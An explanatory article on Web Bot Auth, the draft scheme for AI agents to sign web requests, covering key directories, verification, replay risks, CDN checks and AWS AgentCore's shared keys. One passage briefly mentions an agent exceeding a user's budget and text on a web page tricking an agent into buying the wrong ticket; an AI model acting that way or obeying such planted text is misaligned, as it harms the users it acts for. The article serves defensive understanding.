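# Signed web requests from AI agents and the operators behind them

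## Why do websites want agents to sign their requests?

A signed web request is an ordinary request for a web page with a cryptographic signature attached. The software that sends it holds a secret key, and the website can use a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the request. The best-known scheme is Web Bot Auth, which engineers from Cloudflare and Google are writing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an IETF working group adopted the scheme on 1 September 2026, though it is still a working draft.

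The scheme is for agents, which here means any programs that send web requests automatically, whether a company runs them for its own purposes or a person has given them instructions. Older texts call these programs bots. Site owners have wanted to tell bots apart for about as long as search engines have existed, but their methods work well for some operators and badly for most.

### The parties to a request

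Suppose a person (the user) asks an AI agent to find the cheapest return flight to New York next month, an example adapted from Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. The operator is the company that runs the agent and would control its signing key. To look up fares, the agent opens an airline's website, perhaps in a remote browser, which runs on a company's servers instead of the user's computer. The browser sends a request, which begins with a line naming the page to fetch. After that line come the headers, which are labelled lines of further information about the sender.

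That request may not go straight to the airline. Many site owners use a content-delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers receive and filter traffic before it reaches the site. Cloudflare is one of the largest CDNs, and *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web is behind its network. The CDN can refuse the agent's request, test the agent before deciding, or forward the request to the airline's own server, which technical documents call the origin. Either the site or the CDN can check signatures, according to the IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

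By the end of this trip, the airline has the name of a page, some headers and the network address of a machine that belongs to the operator or its server provider. None of this identifies the user unless the user logs in. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) starts from the problem that agents act for millions of people, while the servers they visit deal only with intermediaries.

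A search engine's crawler is a simpler case because the company that runs it also decides where it goes and keeps what it collects. A site owner who blocks the crawler refuses one company. The flight-booking agent's operator supplies the software, but the users choose the tasks, so blocking the agent turns away all of its users. Some bots fall between these two cases. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists bots that work for a single end user, a group of users, a company or government, or several of these at once, and concludes that "bot vs. human" is probably an unhelpful way to divide traffic.

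Crawlers gathering training data still account for most AI-related traffic, making up 67.5% of it according to figures from the security company HUMAN Security, reported in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how little of this traffic there was to begin with.

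### How much web traffic is automated

The most widely quoted measure is the share of HTTP requests for HTML pages that come from bots, published on Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, a public page of statistics from Cloudflare's network. (HTTP is the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange data, and HTML is the format of a web page itself, as opposed to its pictures and scripts.) *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 12 October 2026) gives the most recent published figure, 57.4%. *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (Tyson, 2026) reports that in early June the split was 57.5% bots and 42.5% humans.

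That tenth of a point is too small to indicate a decline. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, also from June, put the share at about 56% and noted that it had reached 62% within the previous week. The share also varies widely by place, and was above 90% for Gibraltar.

Weiss (2026), using Cloudflare's data for the first quarter of the year, found that bots made over half of HTML page requests but only 30.5% of all web traffic. A likely reason for the gap is that a person's browser also fetches a page's images, fonts and scripts, while many crawlers fetch only the text. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) says that more than half of the "traffic" reaching its customers' sites is automated, but it would be more accurate to say "page requests".

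The date of the crossover is uncertain for similar reasons. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted in March 2026 that bot traffic would pass human traffic at the end of 2027. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, by September he was saying it had happened in May 2026, yet his own company's first-quarter figure already had bots at more than half of traffic.

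Other companies report different figures. The French technology group Thales put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before (Williams, 2026, *Bots make up 53% of web traffic, Thales report says*). The analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov that there is no standard method and that no company can see the whole web. Whatever the denominator, these counts also miss some bots, because a bot is counted only if it declares itself or detection software recognises it, and agents that drive a real browser and behave like people often escape detection. Detection software also mistakes real visitors for bots. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which such systems wrongly obstructed between 7% and 15% of real traffic. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the published one, though "around half of page requests" seems safe.

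### What site owners want to know

Websites can deal with some bot problems without knowing who sent the bots. An overloaded site can slow down whatever is sending too many requests, and Nottingham points out that this depends on the sender's behaviour, not its identity. A site owner who only wants to leave bots out of the visitor statistics doesn't need to know who sent them either.

Site owners need to know who operates a bot if they want to treat it differently from others. An owner may want to admit a search engine but refuse a company that collects training data, or let a monitoring service through a firewall that blocks other bots. Sites use a file called robots.txt to state which bots may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. To check whether a crawler obeys the file, or to enforce it, the owner also has to know who operates the crawler.

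Operators have their own reasons to want signed requests. If their bot has a good record, they would like to keep that record when the bot moves to new servers, and to avoid blame for what impostors do. Site owners and honest operators therefore both need an identifier that stays with the operator and that nobody else can claim. How far site owners should use such an identifier to shut bots out is a separate and much more contested question.

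### The User-Agent header

The oldest label is a header called User-Agent, in which the sending software gives its name. Cloudflare's *Forget IPs* (2025), the blog post that proposed signatures as a replacement, uses the made-up name MyBotCrawler/1.1. The header is free text, so anyone can write a ten-line program that sends the name of Google's crawler, and a site that relies on the name alone will let the program in. If the program misbehaves and the site owner blocks that name, the block also shuts out Google's real crawler.

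The most common impersonation is of a browser, and it isn't always malicious. Sites use the User-Agent header to decide which version of a page to serve, so an agent that controls a copy of Chrome has good reason to send Chrome's name and get a page Chrome can display. According to Cloudflare, agents often send Chrome's User-Agent because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers. The airline's logs then show the agent as a person using Chrome. The header can hold several names, so an honest agent can add its own after Chrome's, but the added name is as easy to copy as any other.

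### Published address ranges

Every request also comes from an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and a sender who uses someone else's address won't receive the reply. Operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their bots use, and site owners check requests against them. Microsoft's Bing has published its list since November 2021. Google keeps separate lists for different kinds of crawler and switched from weekly to daily updates in March 2025, as Rijo reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and Amazon also publish lists.

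The method suits a company that has sole use of its addresses, but most operators rent computing from a cloud provider that owns the addresses. Cloudflare gives the example of its own Workers service, which runs customers' programs and can send several companies' requests from the same address. A site owner who allows that address for one company also allows the others. Blocking it affects every tenant, and Nottingham observes that such blocks tend to stay in place indefinitely, with no notice to those wrongly blocked of why it happened or what they could do about it.

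Addresses also change hands. An operator that moves to new ones, because its provider reorganised or another provider was cheaper, loses the reputation it had built, and whoever gets the old addresses inherits that reputation, good or bad. An operator can avoid this by buying a dedicated block, but Meunier and Major describe that as expensive, slow and specialist work, and the block may have a history that the buyer has to check first.

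### Reverse DNS

A third method brings in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names such as example.com into IP addresses. It can also run backwards, from an address to a name. Matt Cutts of Google published the procedure for checking Google's crawler in September 2006, after site owners had asked for one, and Rijo notes that it is still Google's default recommendation. It has two steps:

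1. The site takes the address that the request came from and looks up the name registered to it. For Google's main crawler the name should end in one of a few Google domains, such as googlebot.com.
2. The site then looks up that name in the ordinary direction and checks that it leads back to the same address.

The second lookup stops a forger. Whoever controls an address can register any name against it, including one ending in googlebot.com. But only Google controls the entries under googlebot.com, and those will not point to the forger's machine.

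Reverse DNS is a sound defence against fake Googlebots and has lasted twenty years, but it authenticates only an address. If five tenants share a machine, the lookup returns the same result for all five, and an operator on rented servers may be unable to set the reverse entry. The method therefore suits large crawlers with their own networks but does little for small operators or for agents in remote browsers hosted by someone else.

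### Secrets and signatures

Another option is for the operator to agree on a password with each site instead of relying on addresses. The agent includes the password in every request, and the site checks that it matches. Many services already work this way with their business partners.

Shared secrets are impractical on the open web, where an agent may visit a site that its operator has never heard of. Each pair of operator and site needs its own secret, so a thousand operators and a million sites would need a billion secrets, each agreed in advance and replaced from time to time. An operator could give every site the same secret, but whoever can check a secret can also use it, so any of those sites could pose as the agent at all the others, and one leak would compromise the secret at every site.

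Public-key signatures separate those two abilities. The operator generates a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related large numbers, then publishes one and keeps the other private. To sign a message, the operator uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string that fits only that message. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one character of the signed text has changed.

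Deriving the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. A million sites can therefore hold the public key and check the agent's signatures without being able to forge them. Forging a signature requires the private key, so the scheme's security depends on the operator keeping that key safe. The thousand operators now need a thousand key pairs instead of a billion secrets, and no operator has to be in touch with a site beforehand. The signature also travels inside the request, so a site can check it regardless of which rented machine sent the request or who else was using that machine.

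On 15 May 2025 Cloudflare proposed that agents sign their requests in this way and include a header showing where the site, or the CDN in front of it, can find the public key. It put forward two techniques, signing parts of the request and presenting a certificate while setting up the connection. It prioritized the first because it built on an existing standard and was easier to adopt.

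## How does an agent sign a request, and how does a site check it?

Web Bot Auth uses almost no new cryptography. It applies the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures*, a standard from February 2024 that engineers usually call RFC 9421. The standard specifies how to turn chosen parts of a request into text, how to sign that text, and which headers carry the result. Each application decides which parts to sign and where to look for the public key. Mastodon, a social network of independent servers, sends signatures under the same standard, and *A reasonably practical guide to validating RFC 9421 HTTP Signatures for ActivityPub* (Eden, 2026) is meant to help developers who have struggled to parse them.

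Web Bot Auth specifies both for agents, but it is a draft and may still change. The working group's first version, numbered 00, expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Meunier and Major used a different format for one of the headers in earlier versions, and some agents still use that format.

### Publishing a key

The operator first generates a key pair. Meunier and Major accept the public-key algorithms on an official list for signed HTTP messages and rule out shared secrets. Their main examples use Ed25519, an algorithm with a 32-byte public key and a 64-byte signature. They also give examples using RSA, an older algorithm, with signatures four times as long.

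The agent needs access to the private key whenever it sends a request. The operator puts the public key in a key directory, a small file on its own domain, always at the path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Internet standards reserve paths that begin with `/.well-known/` for files of this kind, so anyone who knows the operator's domain name also knows where to find its keys. The reserved path also distinguishes the operator's keys from any that a customer might post on a site that lets customers create pages, because the path belongs to whoever runs the domain.

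For the test key in the draft, the directory contains the following (with line breaks added):

```
{"keys": [{
  "kty": "OKP",
  "crv": "Ed25519",
  "kid": "poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x": "JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs",
  "use": "sig"
}]}
```

This is a JSON Web Key Set, a general format for lists of keys that many login systems already use. The `kty` and `crv` fields give the type of key, and `use` marks it as a key for signatures. The `x` field holds the public key itself, encoded as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. An operator can also add `nbf` and `exp`, the times when the key becomes valid and when it expires. In one sample directory in the draft, the key is valid for thirty days.

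The remaining field, `kid`, is the key thumbprint, a short identifier that anyone can compute from the public key. For an Ed25519 key, it is the SHA-256 hash of the `crv`, `kty` and `x` fields, in that order and without spaces. SHA-256 is a function that reduces a text of any length to 32 bytes, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same result. The directory encodes those 32 bytes as 43 characters. No central body has to hand out identifiers, and a verifier (the site or CDN that checks the signature) can check that the operator labelled the key correctly by recomputing the thumbprint.

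The draft contains a labelling mistake of this sort. The thirty-day key in its sample directory has the same `x` as the test key but a different `kid`. A thumbprint depends only on the key, so the two `kid` values can't both be right. The examples in the draft's appendix are better for testing new software, because the directory and the signed requests there agree.

The operator must serve the directory over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, because the encrypted connection assures the verifier that the file came from that domain. The server must also answer with the success code 200, since verifiers may not follow a redirect to another address. An operator that wants sites to tell two of its agents apart should give each agent its own key and directory. This requires two domains or subdomains, because each domain or subdomain has only one well-known path.

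Anyone can copy another operator's public key into their own directory. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that the server also sign the directory, once for each key in it, to show that it has the matching private keys. Each signature covers the domain name and a hash of the file, so a copy on another domain would fail the check. A verifier that fetches the directory itself can skip this check. But Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, advise verifiers to ignore any key without such a proof if they found it through a Signature Agent Card, a file in which an operator describes its agent.

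Operators can also point to a key set at another address, or to a Signature Agent Card that leads to one. Another draft proposes adding a Signature-Key header to help verifiers find keys.

### Choosing what to sign

The agent signs selected parts of the request, which RFC 9421 calls components. Signing the whole request would be impractical because the machines between an agent and a site often add or change headers, and a signature fails verification if a header it covers has changed.

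| Component | What it ties the signature to | Status in Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | The site's host name | Compulsory, unless the agent signs `@target-uri` |
| `@target-uri` | The full address of the page, including any search terms in it | Compulsory, unless the agent signs `@authority` |
| `signature-agent` | The address where the operator publishes its keys | Compulsory |
| `@method` | The type of request, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit a form | Optional |
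| `@path` | One page or file on the site | Optional |
| `@query-param` | One named search term in the address | Optional |
| `content-digest` | The body of the request, such as the contents of a form | Optional |

If the flight-booking agent signs only the required minimum, with the host name, its signature is valid for every page on the airline's website, whether the request is a fare search or a form submission. Until the signature expires, someone without the key could copy and reuse it, which is called replay. Meunier and Major advise agents to sign more of the request to limit this, but the draft doesn't require it.

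Signing a page's full address is the most specific choice, but some intermediaries reorder the search terms in an address to store pages more efficiently, which breaks the signature. Signing the path and individual search terms instead avoids this problem.

No component covers the body directly. To protect it, an agent must compute a hash of the body, send it in the Content-Digest header, and sign that header. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests are GET requests, which rarely have a body, and because a compulsory hash would force agents to hold a whole upload in memory before sending any of it. The hash matters little for a fare search but a good deal for a form with a passenger's name and card number, because without it somebody able to alter the request could change the form without invalidating the signature.

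Signatures specific to one request also use more bandwidth. When an agent sends many requests over one connection, header compression can replace a repeated header with a reference to the earlier copy. A signature that covers only the host name could stay the same for hours and compress well, while one that covers the path changes with every page. Meunier and Major don't accept this as a reason to sign less of the request, because anyone who sees the repeated signature can reuse it.

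### Times, identifiers and the tag

Every signature also carries parameters, which are facts about the signature itself. Four are compulsory:

- `created` and `expires` are the times between which the signature is good, in seconds since the start of 1970.
- `keyid` is the thumbprint of the signing key.
- `tag` is always `web-bot-auth`. A server that also exchanges messages with Mastodon can use it to tell the two kinds of signature apart.

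Meunier and Major recommend a signature lifetime of no more than 24 hours. A shorter lifetime is safer, but a very short one causes problems when the agent's and verifier's clocks differ. If signatures last thirty seconds and the agent's clock is a minute slow, every signature will have expired by the time it arrives.

An agent can add a `nonce`, a value meant for a single signature. A verifier that records nonces can detect when one is reused. The current draft has no nonce rules of its own and refers developers to RFC 9421, so verifiers can't assume a signature will include a nonce.

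### A worked example

The draft includes test vectors, which are examples with known answers that developers can use to check their software. In the Ed25519 example, an agent sends a request to example.com, and its operator publishes keys at signature-agent.test. The agent first assembles the text to be signed, which RFC 9421 calls the signature base. This text has three lines, and the table splits the long third line into pieces and shortens its nonce.

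| Text | What it does |
|---|---|
| `"@authority": example.com` | Line 1 gives the host name of the site |
| `"signature-agent";key="agent2": "https://signature-agent.test"` | Line 2 gives the operator's address, as it appears in the Signature-Agent header under the label `agent2` |
| `"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2")` | Line 3 starts with a list, in brackets, of the components on the lines above it, in the same order |
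| `;created=1735689600` | Line 3 continues with the creation time, which works out as midnight (UTC) at the start of 1 January 2025 |
| `;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"` | The thumbprint, which matches the one in the directory |
| `;alg="ed25519"` | The name of the algorithm, which is optional |
| `;expires=4889289600` | The expiry time |
| `;nonce="n9p433xm..."` | The nonce, which encodes 64 bytes |
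| `;tag="web-bot-auth"` | The tag, which ends line 3 |

Signing the second line stops anyone from later swapping in a different operator's address. The third line is also signed, so extending the expiry time or dropping a component from the list invalidates the signature.

The agent then signs the whole text with its private key and adds three headers to the request:

- `Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"` tells the verifier where to find the keys.
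- `Signature-Input: sig2=(...)` repeats the third line of the signature base from the opening bracket to the tag, so that the verifier knows what the agent signed and with which key.
- `Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj...:` holds the 64-byte result between its colons. In full it runs to 88 characters.

The label `sig2` links the last two headers. Signatures need labels because a request can carry two of them, such as one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses.

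This example is unsafe to use in a working agent. Its signature expires in December 2124, a hundred years after it was created. Meunier and Major chose a distant date so that the test would keep working, and they warn that such a signature could be reused at that host for any page and any type of request. The private key is published in an appendix to RFC 9421, so verifiers should reject it in real traffic. Developers can try it out on a demonstration server run by Cloudflare, which uses the same key.

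The example also breaks one of the draft's rules. In their latest round of changes, Meunier and Major required the Signature-Agent entry to have the same label as its signature, but the example labels the entry `agent2` and the signature `sig2`. A verifier that applied the rule strictly could reject the example. The mismatch is probably left over from an earlier version, but software built from the examples could be incompatible with software built from the rules.

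### Checking the signature

When the request reaches example.com, the verifier works through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it can't parse them, it may reply with error 400, the usual code for a malformed request. A Signature-Agent value that begins with a double quotation mark is in the older format, which the verifier may accept.
2. It looks at the tag and can ignore any signature without `web-bot-auth`.
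3. It takes the operator's address from Signature-Agent and the thumbprint from `keyid`, then looks for that key among the keys it has stored for that address. If the key isn't there, it can fetch the directory.
4. It compares the creation and expiry times with its own clock. It can also set a limit of its own and refuse signatures with very long lifetimes.
5. It rebuilds the signature base, using the request it has actually received.
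6. It runs the Ed25519 check on the rebuilt text, the signature and the public key.

Much of the protection comes from the fifth step. The agent never sends the signature base, so the verifier has to rebuild the same text itself, character for character. If somebody copies the three headers onto a request to a different website, the verifier there puts its own host name on the first line, so the text no longer matches and the check fails. The IETF standard requires each component to be written in one fixed form because even a stray space would make a genuine signature fail.

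In the third step, Meunier and Major require verifiers to look up a key by its thumbprint and the Signature-Agent address together. Because thumbprints are unique, a programmer might keep all known keys in one table and search by thumbprint alone, but this would let one operator impersonate another. Suppose a verifier has stored a key published by the operator of a.example. That operator then sends a request that names b.example in Signature-Agent and signs it with the a.example key. A verifier that searches only by thumbprint finds the key, confirms the signature, and credits the request to b.example. The operator of b.example could not stop this or even notice it, because the verifier never fetches b.example's directory.

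If verification succeeds, the verifier has an address and a key that belongs to that address. The site can then use the address as it would an IP address or a User-Agent name, for instance to sort its logs or limit the number of requests.

### Verified, invalid and unverified

Meunier and Major advise verifiers to distinguish three results. A request is verified if the key belongs to the address and every check succeeds. It is invalid if a check fails, for example because the signature has expired or doesn't match the text. It is unverified if the verifier lacks the information to decide because the operator's directory is down or doesn't contain the key.

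An impostor's request can be either invalid or unverified, depending on how it is signed. Suppose an impostor puts a famous search engine's address in Signature-Agent. If the impostor also copies the search engine's thumbprint and invents a signature, the signature won't match the key and the request is invalid. If the impostor instead signs correctly with their own key, the verifier fetches the search engine's directory, doesn't find that key, and has to class the request as unverified. An honest agent gets the same result when its operator's server isn't working properly.

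A site therefore shouldn't trust an unverified request because of the address it names, but the lack of verification isn't proof of bad intent either. Meunier and Major suggest that sites treat the result as one signal among several and handle the request with their existing bot filters, such as checks on IP addresses. They take the same view of unsigned requests, from which a verifier learns nothing about the sender.

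Sometimes a verifier has the key from another source, such as a shared list, but no proof that the key belongs to the address in the request. It can still check the signature, but it may attribute the request only to "the holder of this key", identified by the key's thumbprint. If the operator changes its key, the verifier cannot connect the new key to the old one.

### Fetching and storing keys

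An agent's first visit to a site is slower than later ones because the verifier has to fetch the directory from the operator's server. After that, the verifier uses a stored copy, or cache. The operator sets the copy's lifetime in the Cache-Control header, and the draft's example allows 86,400 seconds, or one day. At that setting, the verifier fetches the directory about once a day, even if the agent sends the site 50,000 requests a day.

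Fetching also carries risks, because the verifier is contacting an address that a stranger chose. An attacker could give the address of a machine on the site's private network, which outsiders can't reach, and trick the site's server into sending it a request. The attacker could also point to an enormous file or to a server that replies one byte at a time. Meunier and Major recommend blocking private addresses and limiting the size of the file, the number of keys in it and the time allowed for a reply. If many requests name the same new directory at the same time, the verifier should fetch it only once.

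The verifier's fetch is also an automated request, so the operator's own bot filter might block it. If the operator requires a signature to fetch its directory, each side could end up needing the other's keys before it will answer. The draft advises operators to keep the directory open to ordinary fetches.

When a fetch fails, the verifier can remember the failure for up to five minutes, so that neither server has to handle repeated requests that are likely to fail. It must not delete an older stored copy of the directory. Meunier and Major distinguish a missing key from a failed fetch. If the directory loads and a key is missing from it, the operator has withdrawn that key and the verifier must stop using it. If the directory doesn't load, the failure doesn't show whether any key has been withdrawn. If verifiers deleted the stored keys anyway, a short outage at the operator would have the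 same effect as withdrawing all its keys at every site that tried to refresh its copy during the outage.

Checking a signature also takes some processing time on every request. A busy site can check the signature once and then give the agent a session credential, much as a website gives a logged-in person a cookie. Later requests are faster to check, but anyone who steals the credential can use it, so it should expire no later than the signature and allow access to no more of the site than the signature covered.

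### Replacing a key

Operators should replace their keys from time to time, which engineers call key rotation. A site recognises an operator by its directory's address, not its key, so the operator keeps its reputation when the key changes. The operator adds the new key to the directory ahead of time, leaves the old one there until it expires, and then removes it.

How early an operator has to publish a new key depends on how long verifiers store their copies of its directory. Suppose they keep the directory for a day and the operator wants to start signing with a new key on Friday morning. If it publishes the key at the last minute, a verifier that refreshed its copy on Thursday evening won't have it. That verifier may fetch the directory early when it meets an unknown thumbprint, but it doesn't have to, and until it does, the agent's requests count as unverified. Publishing the key by Thursday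 morning avoids the problem.

The same delay applies when an operator removes a key. A verifier with a day-old copy may still accept the key for up to a day after the operator deletes it. This is harmless in a planned change but more serious after a theft, because the draft gives operators no way to notify verifiers that a key is no longer safe.

A shorter lifetime for stored copies would reduce both delays, but verifiers would have to fetch new copies more often and would be more exposed to outages. An operator with a one-hour lifetime can retire a key in an hour. If its server goes down for an afternoon, though, every verifier's copy will expire during the outage, and verifiers that drop expired copies couldn't verify any of the operator's agents until the server came back.

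### Asking for a signature

An agent that can sign may leave some requests unsigned, or sign less of a request than the site wants. The site can then refuse the request with error 403 (forbidden) and use the Accept-Signature header from RFC 9421 to list the components and parameters it wants. For example, an airline might accept a signature over its host name for fare searches but ask for one over the method, the path and a Content-Digest when an agent tries to make a booking. If the agent is willing, it repeats the request with a signature that meets those terms.

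The site can also supply a nonce in this way. A signature that includes the nonce must have been created after the site's reply, so it can't be a copy of an older one. If a signature or nonce is reused more than the site's policy allows, the site can ask for a new signature with error 429 (too many requests).

Asking for a signature adds a round trip, and a site can't sensibly ask every visitor. A person's browser has no signing key for Web Bot Auth and would just show the error, so a site that demanded signatures from everyone would turn away its human visitors. It needs some other reason to think a visitor is an agent before it asks. Meunier and Major let agents decide whether to sign and let sites decide how to treat agents that don't.

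### Checking at the CDN or at the site

A site that checks signatures itself has all the evidence and applies its own rules, but it also has to run the software, fetch operators' key directories and store the keys. A CDN can do this work for many sites. If the same agent visits a thousand sites behind one CDN, the CDN can fetch the operator's directory once instead of each site fetching it separately. The agent's first visit to a small site is then likely to be quick, because the CDN will probably already have the keys from the agent's visits to other sites. However, a mistake in the CDN's stored keys would affect all thousand sites.

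Both the CDN and the site's own server can check the signature, but the CDN must then pass on the signed parts of the request unchanged. CDNs often change them. For instance, a visitor might ask for www.airline.example, while the CDN forwards the request to a server under an internal name. The airline's server would put the internal name on the first line of the signature base, and a valid signature would fail. Meunier and Major ask intermediaries not to strip the signature headers, but a site that wants to check for itself must also make sure that the host name, the path and any other signed headers reach its server unchanged.

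Alternatively, the CDN can check the signature and pass the result to the site, for example in a header of its own. This is simpler, but the site has to trust the CDN's check and be sure that the result came from the CDN. If the airline's server accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, an impostor can bypass the CDN and send a request with a forged "verified" header, as easily as it could forge a User-Agent name. Meunier and Major therefore say that the result should travel over a trusted channel between the CDN and the site. The site can set one up by, for example, accepting only connections that the CDN has authenticated.

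## What does a valid signature prove, and when can it mislead?

Suppose the flight-booking agent sends the airline a request whose signature passes every check and whose Signature-Agent header gives the address tripfinder.example. The signature doesn't fully establish that a company called Tripfinder (invented for this example) sent the request and will answer for it, though someone reading the airline's logs would naturally conclude this. That conclusion depends on five separate claims, and Web Bot Auth provides evidence for only some of them.

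| Claim | Evidence for it | Does Web Bot Auth supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who held this key signed this text | The signature fits the public key | Yes |
| This web address publishes the key | The verifier fetched the key from there over HTTPS | Yes |
| Whoever runs the domain stands behind the key | The key is in a directory at the reserved path | Only if the operator uses that path |
| Tripfinder owns the domain | Company records, a contract or a third party's checks | No |
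| Tripfinder answers for the agent | Terms of service, a contract or the law | No |

Meunier and Major acknowledge in their draft that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised, and they leave those questions to each site.

### From a key to a domain

Anyone with a copy of a private key can make equally valid signatures. If Tripfinder lends its key to three contractors, the airline can't tell their requests from Tripfinder's own.

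A valid signature also doesn't prove that a key holder sent the request, since anyone could copy a signed message and resend it. In the August 2026 version of the draft, Meunier and Major wrote that a valid signature proves the request came from a holder of the key. In September they narrowed this to the more accurate claim that a holder signed the covered text, and added that someone could still replay the message.

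HTTPS ties the key to the host that served it, but it doesn't show who controls each file on that host. If a web-hosting company lets customers put files on hosting.example, one of them could upload a key file to hosting.example/users/mallory/keys.json and send signed requests that name that address as the key's location. The signatures would be valid, but a verifier that shortened the address to hosting.example in its logs would attribute the customer's requests to the hosting company.

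Domain binding, which relies on the reserved path for key directories, avoids this mistake only if "domain" means the complete host name. Many hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, such as mallory.hosting.example, and the customer controls the reserved path there.

Two domains can publish the same key, so the verifier's conclusion applies only to the combination of address and key that it checked. A site that has checked a key from tripfinder.example can't apply the result to the same key on another domain.

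Meunier and Major go through eight uses from Nottingham's list and find that site owners can manage six of them with a stable address, without knowing the domain. These include limiting heavy visitors, setting access rules and auditing what a bot did. Owners need the domain to match a crawler to a name in robots.txt and to judge any statements that an agent adds to its requests, because those statements are only as trustworthy as the party making them.

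### From a domain to a company

Anyone can register a domain for a few dollars, including one that resembles a famous company's, and publish a valid key directory there. Domains also change owners. If Tripfinder closes and lets tripfinder.example lapse, the next owner can publish a new key at the same address. Verifiers would treat this as an ordinary key replacement, and the new owner would inherit Tripfinder's reputation, just as a cloud provider's new customer inherits the reputation of an IP address from its previous user.

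An operator can also escape a bad reputation by changing domains. If the airline blocks tripfinder.example, the operator can register another domain, generate a new key and start sending requests again the same afternoon, without the airline recognising it. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

Even a company that admits to owning the domain may not be responsible for what the agent did. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes an agent that exceeds its user's budget when booking a trip. To decide who should bear the cost, someone has to find out which parties took part, what authority they had and what they did. The user may have given a vague instruction, the agent may have ignored a clear one, or text on a web page may have tricked the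 agent into buying the wrong ticket. The airline receives the same valid signature in all three cases.

### Two signatures on one request

An agent and the remote browser it uses may belong to different companies, and then both can sign. Meunier and Major give an example in which a user called Alice has an agent that publishes its keys at agent.alice.example. The browser company publishes its own keys at browser.example. Together they request one page, `/resource`, from a site called origin.example:

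1. Alice's agent signs the method (GET), the host name, the path and its own Signature-Agent entry.
2. One second later, the browser signs the same method, host name and path, along with its own Signature-Agent entry. It also signs everything the agent added, which is the agent's address, its list of signed components and its signature.
3. The site checks each signature separately, against the key from the matching address.

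The browser signs the host name and path again so that its signature, like the agent's, fails if somebody moves the headers to a request for another page. If the browser signed only what the agent added, its signature would still pass there, and a careless site might conclude that the browser company had vouched for the new request.

When the browser has to change a part of the request that the agent signed, its own signature must not cover the agent's. The browser signs only for itself and passes on the agent's signature, which will fail verification at the site.

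If both signatures pass, they prove that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent asked the browser company to forward it. Someone with a copy of the agent's signature could rent a browser from the same company and, if the browser accepted customers' headers, attach the copy to a new request for the same page. Both signatures would still be valid. Meunier and Major leave delegation (one party's permission for another to act on its behalf) to a separate specification.

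Developers shouldn't copy this example unchanged. Neither signature has the required expiry time. The address agent.alice.example also appears to tie a key to one person, and sites could use such a key to track its owner, according to the draft's privacy section.

### One key for thousands of developers

In practice, the company that provides the browser may be the only one that signs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents remote browsers to developers through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser. It added Web Bot Auth as a preview feature on 30 October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) promised "trusted, accountable access" and fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to stop bots.

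A developer turns on AWS's request signing with one setting and never handles a key. According to AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025), AWS issues the credentials, signs every request and registers the key directory with Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security, whose filters protect millions of sites. By April 2026, AWS also supported DataDome, another company that filters bots.

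AWS said it would switch to customer-specific keys once the Web Bot Auth protocol was final, which implies that customers share a key until then. The protocol is still a draft, so they probably still share one. Botcrawl's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)*, an entry in a third-party directory of bots, describes a single signed identity for all AgentCore browsers in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

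This leaves the airline with the same problem it had with IP addresses. In *Authenticate legitimate AI agent traffic with AWS WAF Bot Control*, AWS argued that filtering by address fails for AgentCore because thousands of separate workloads share the same addresses. If those workloads also share a key, the airline can use the signature to verify that a request came from AgentCore, but not to identify whose agent sent it.

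An operator normally runs an agent and controls its key, but with AgentCore, the developer runs the agent and AWS controls the key. If an agent fills the airline's booking system with false reservations, the signature identifies AWS, which presumably knows who rented the browser and can close the account. But AWS didn't write the agent or choose its task. The airline can reasonably expect AWS to act on complaints and the developer to answer for the agent's conduct, though it can reach the developer only through AWS.

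The developer may also hold the best evidence. AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes an optional feature that records what an agent did in a session and saves the recordings in the AWS customer's own storage. An airline investigating false reservations might therefore depend on records kept by the party it suspects.

AWS illustrates the benefit of separate keys with an imaginary financial company, FinCo. A supplier could let FinCo's agents make 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts and block all other signed agents. The supplier can't enforce these rules by signature if FinCo's agents share a key with everyone else's.

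Kernel, which also provides remote browsers, instead tells customers to generate their own keys for production use and publish them on their own domains. A site then sees the developer's domain, but the developer has more work and starts without the reputation of a large platform.

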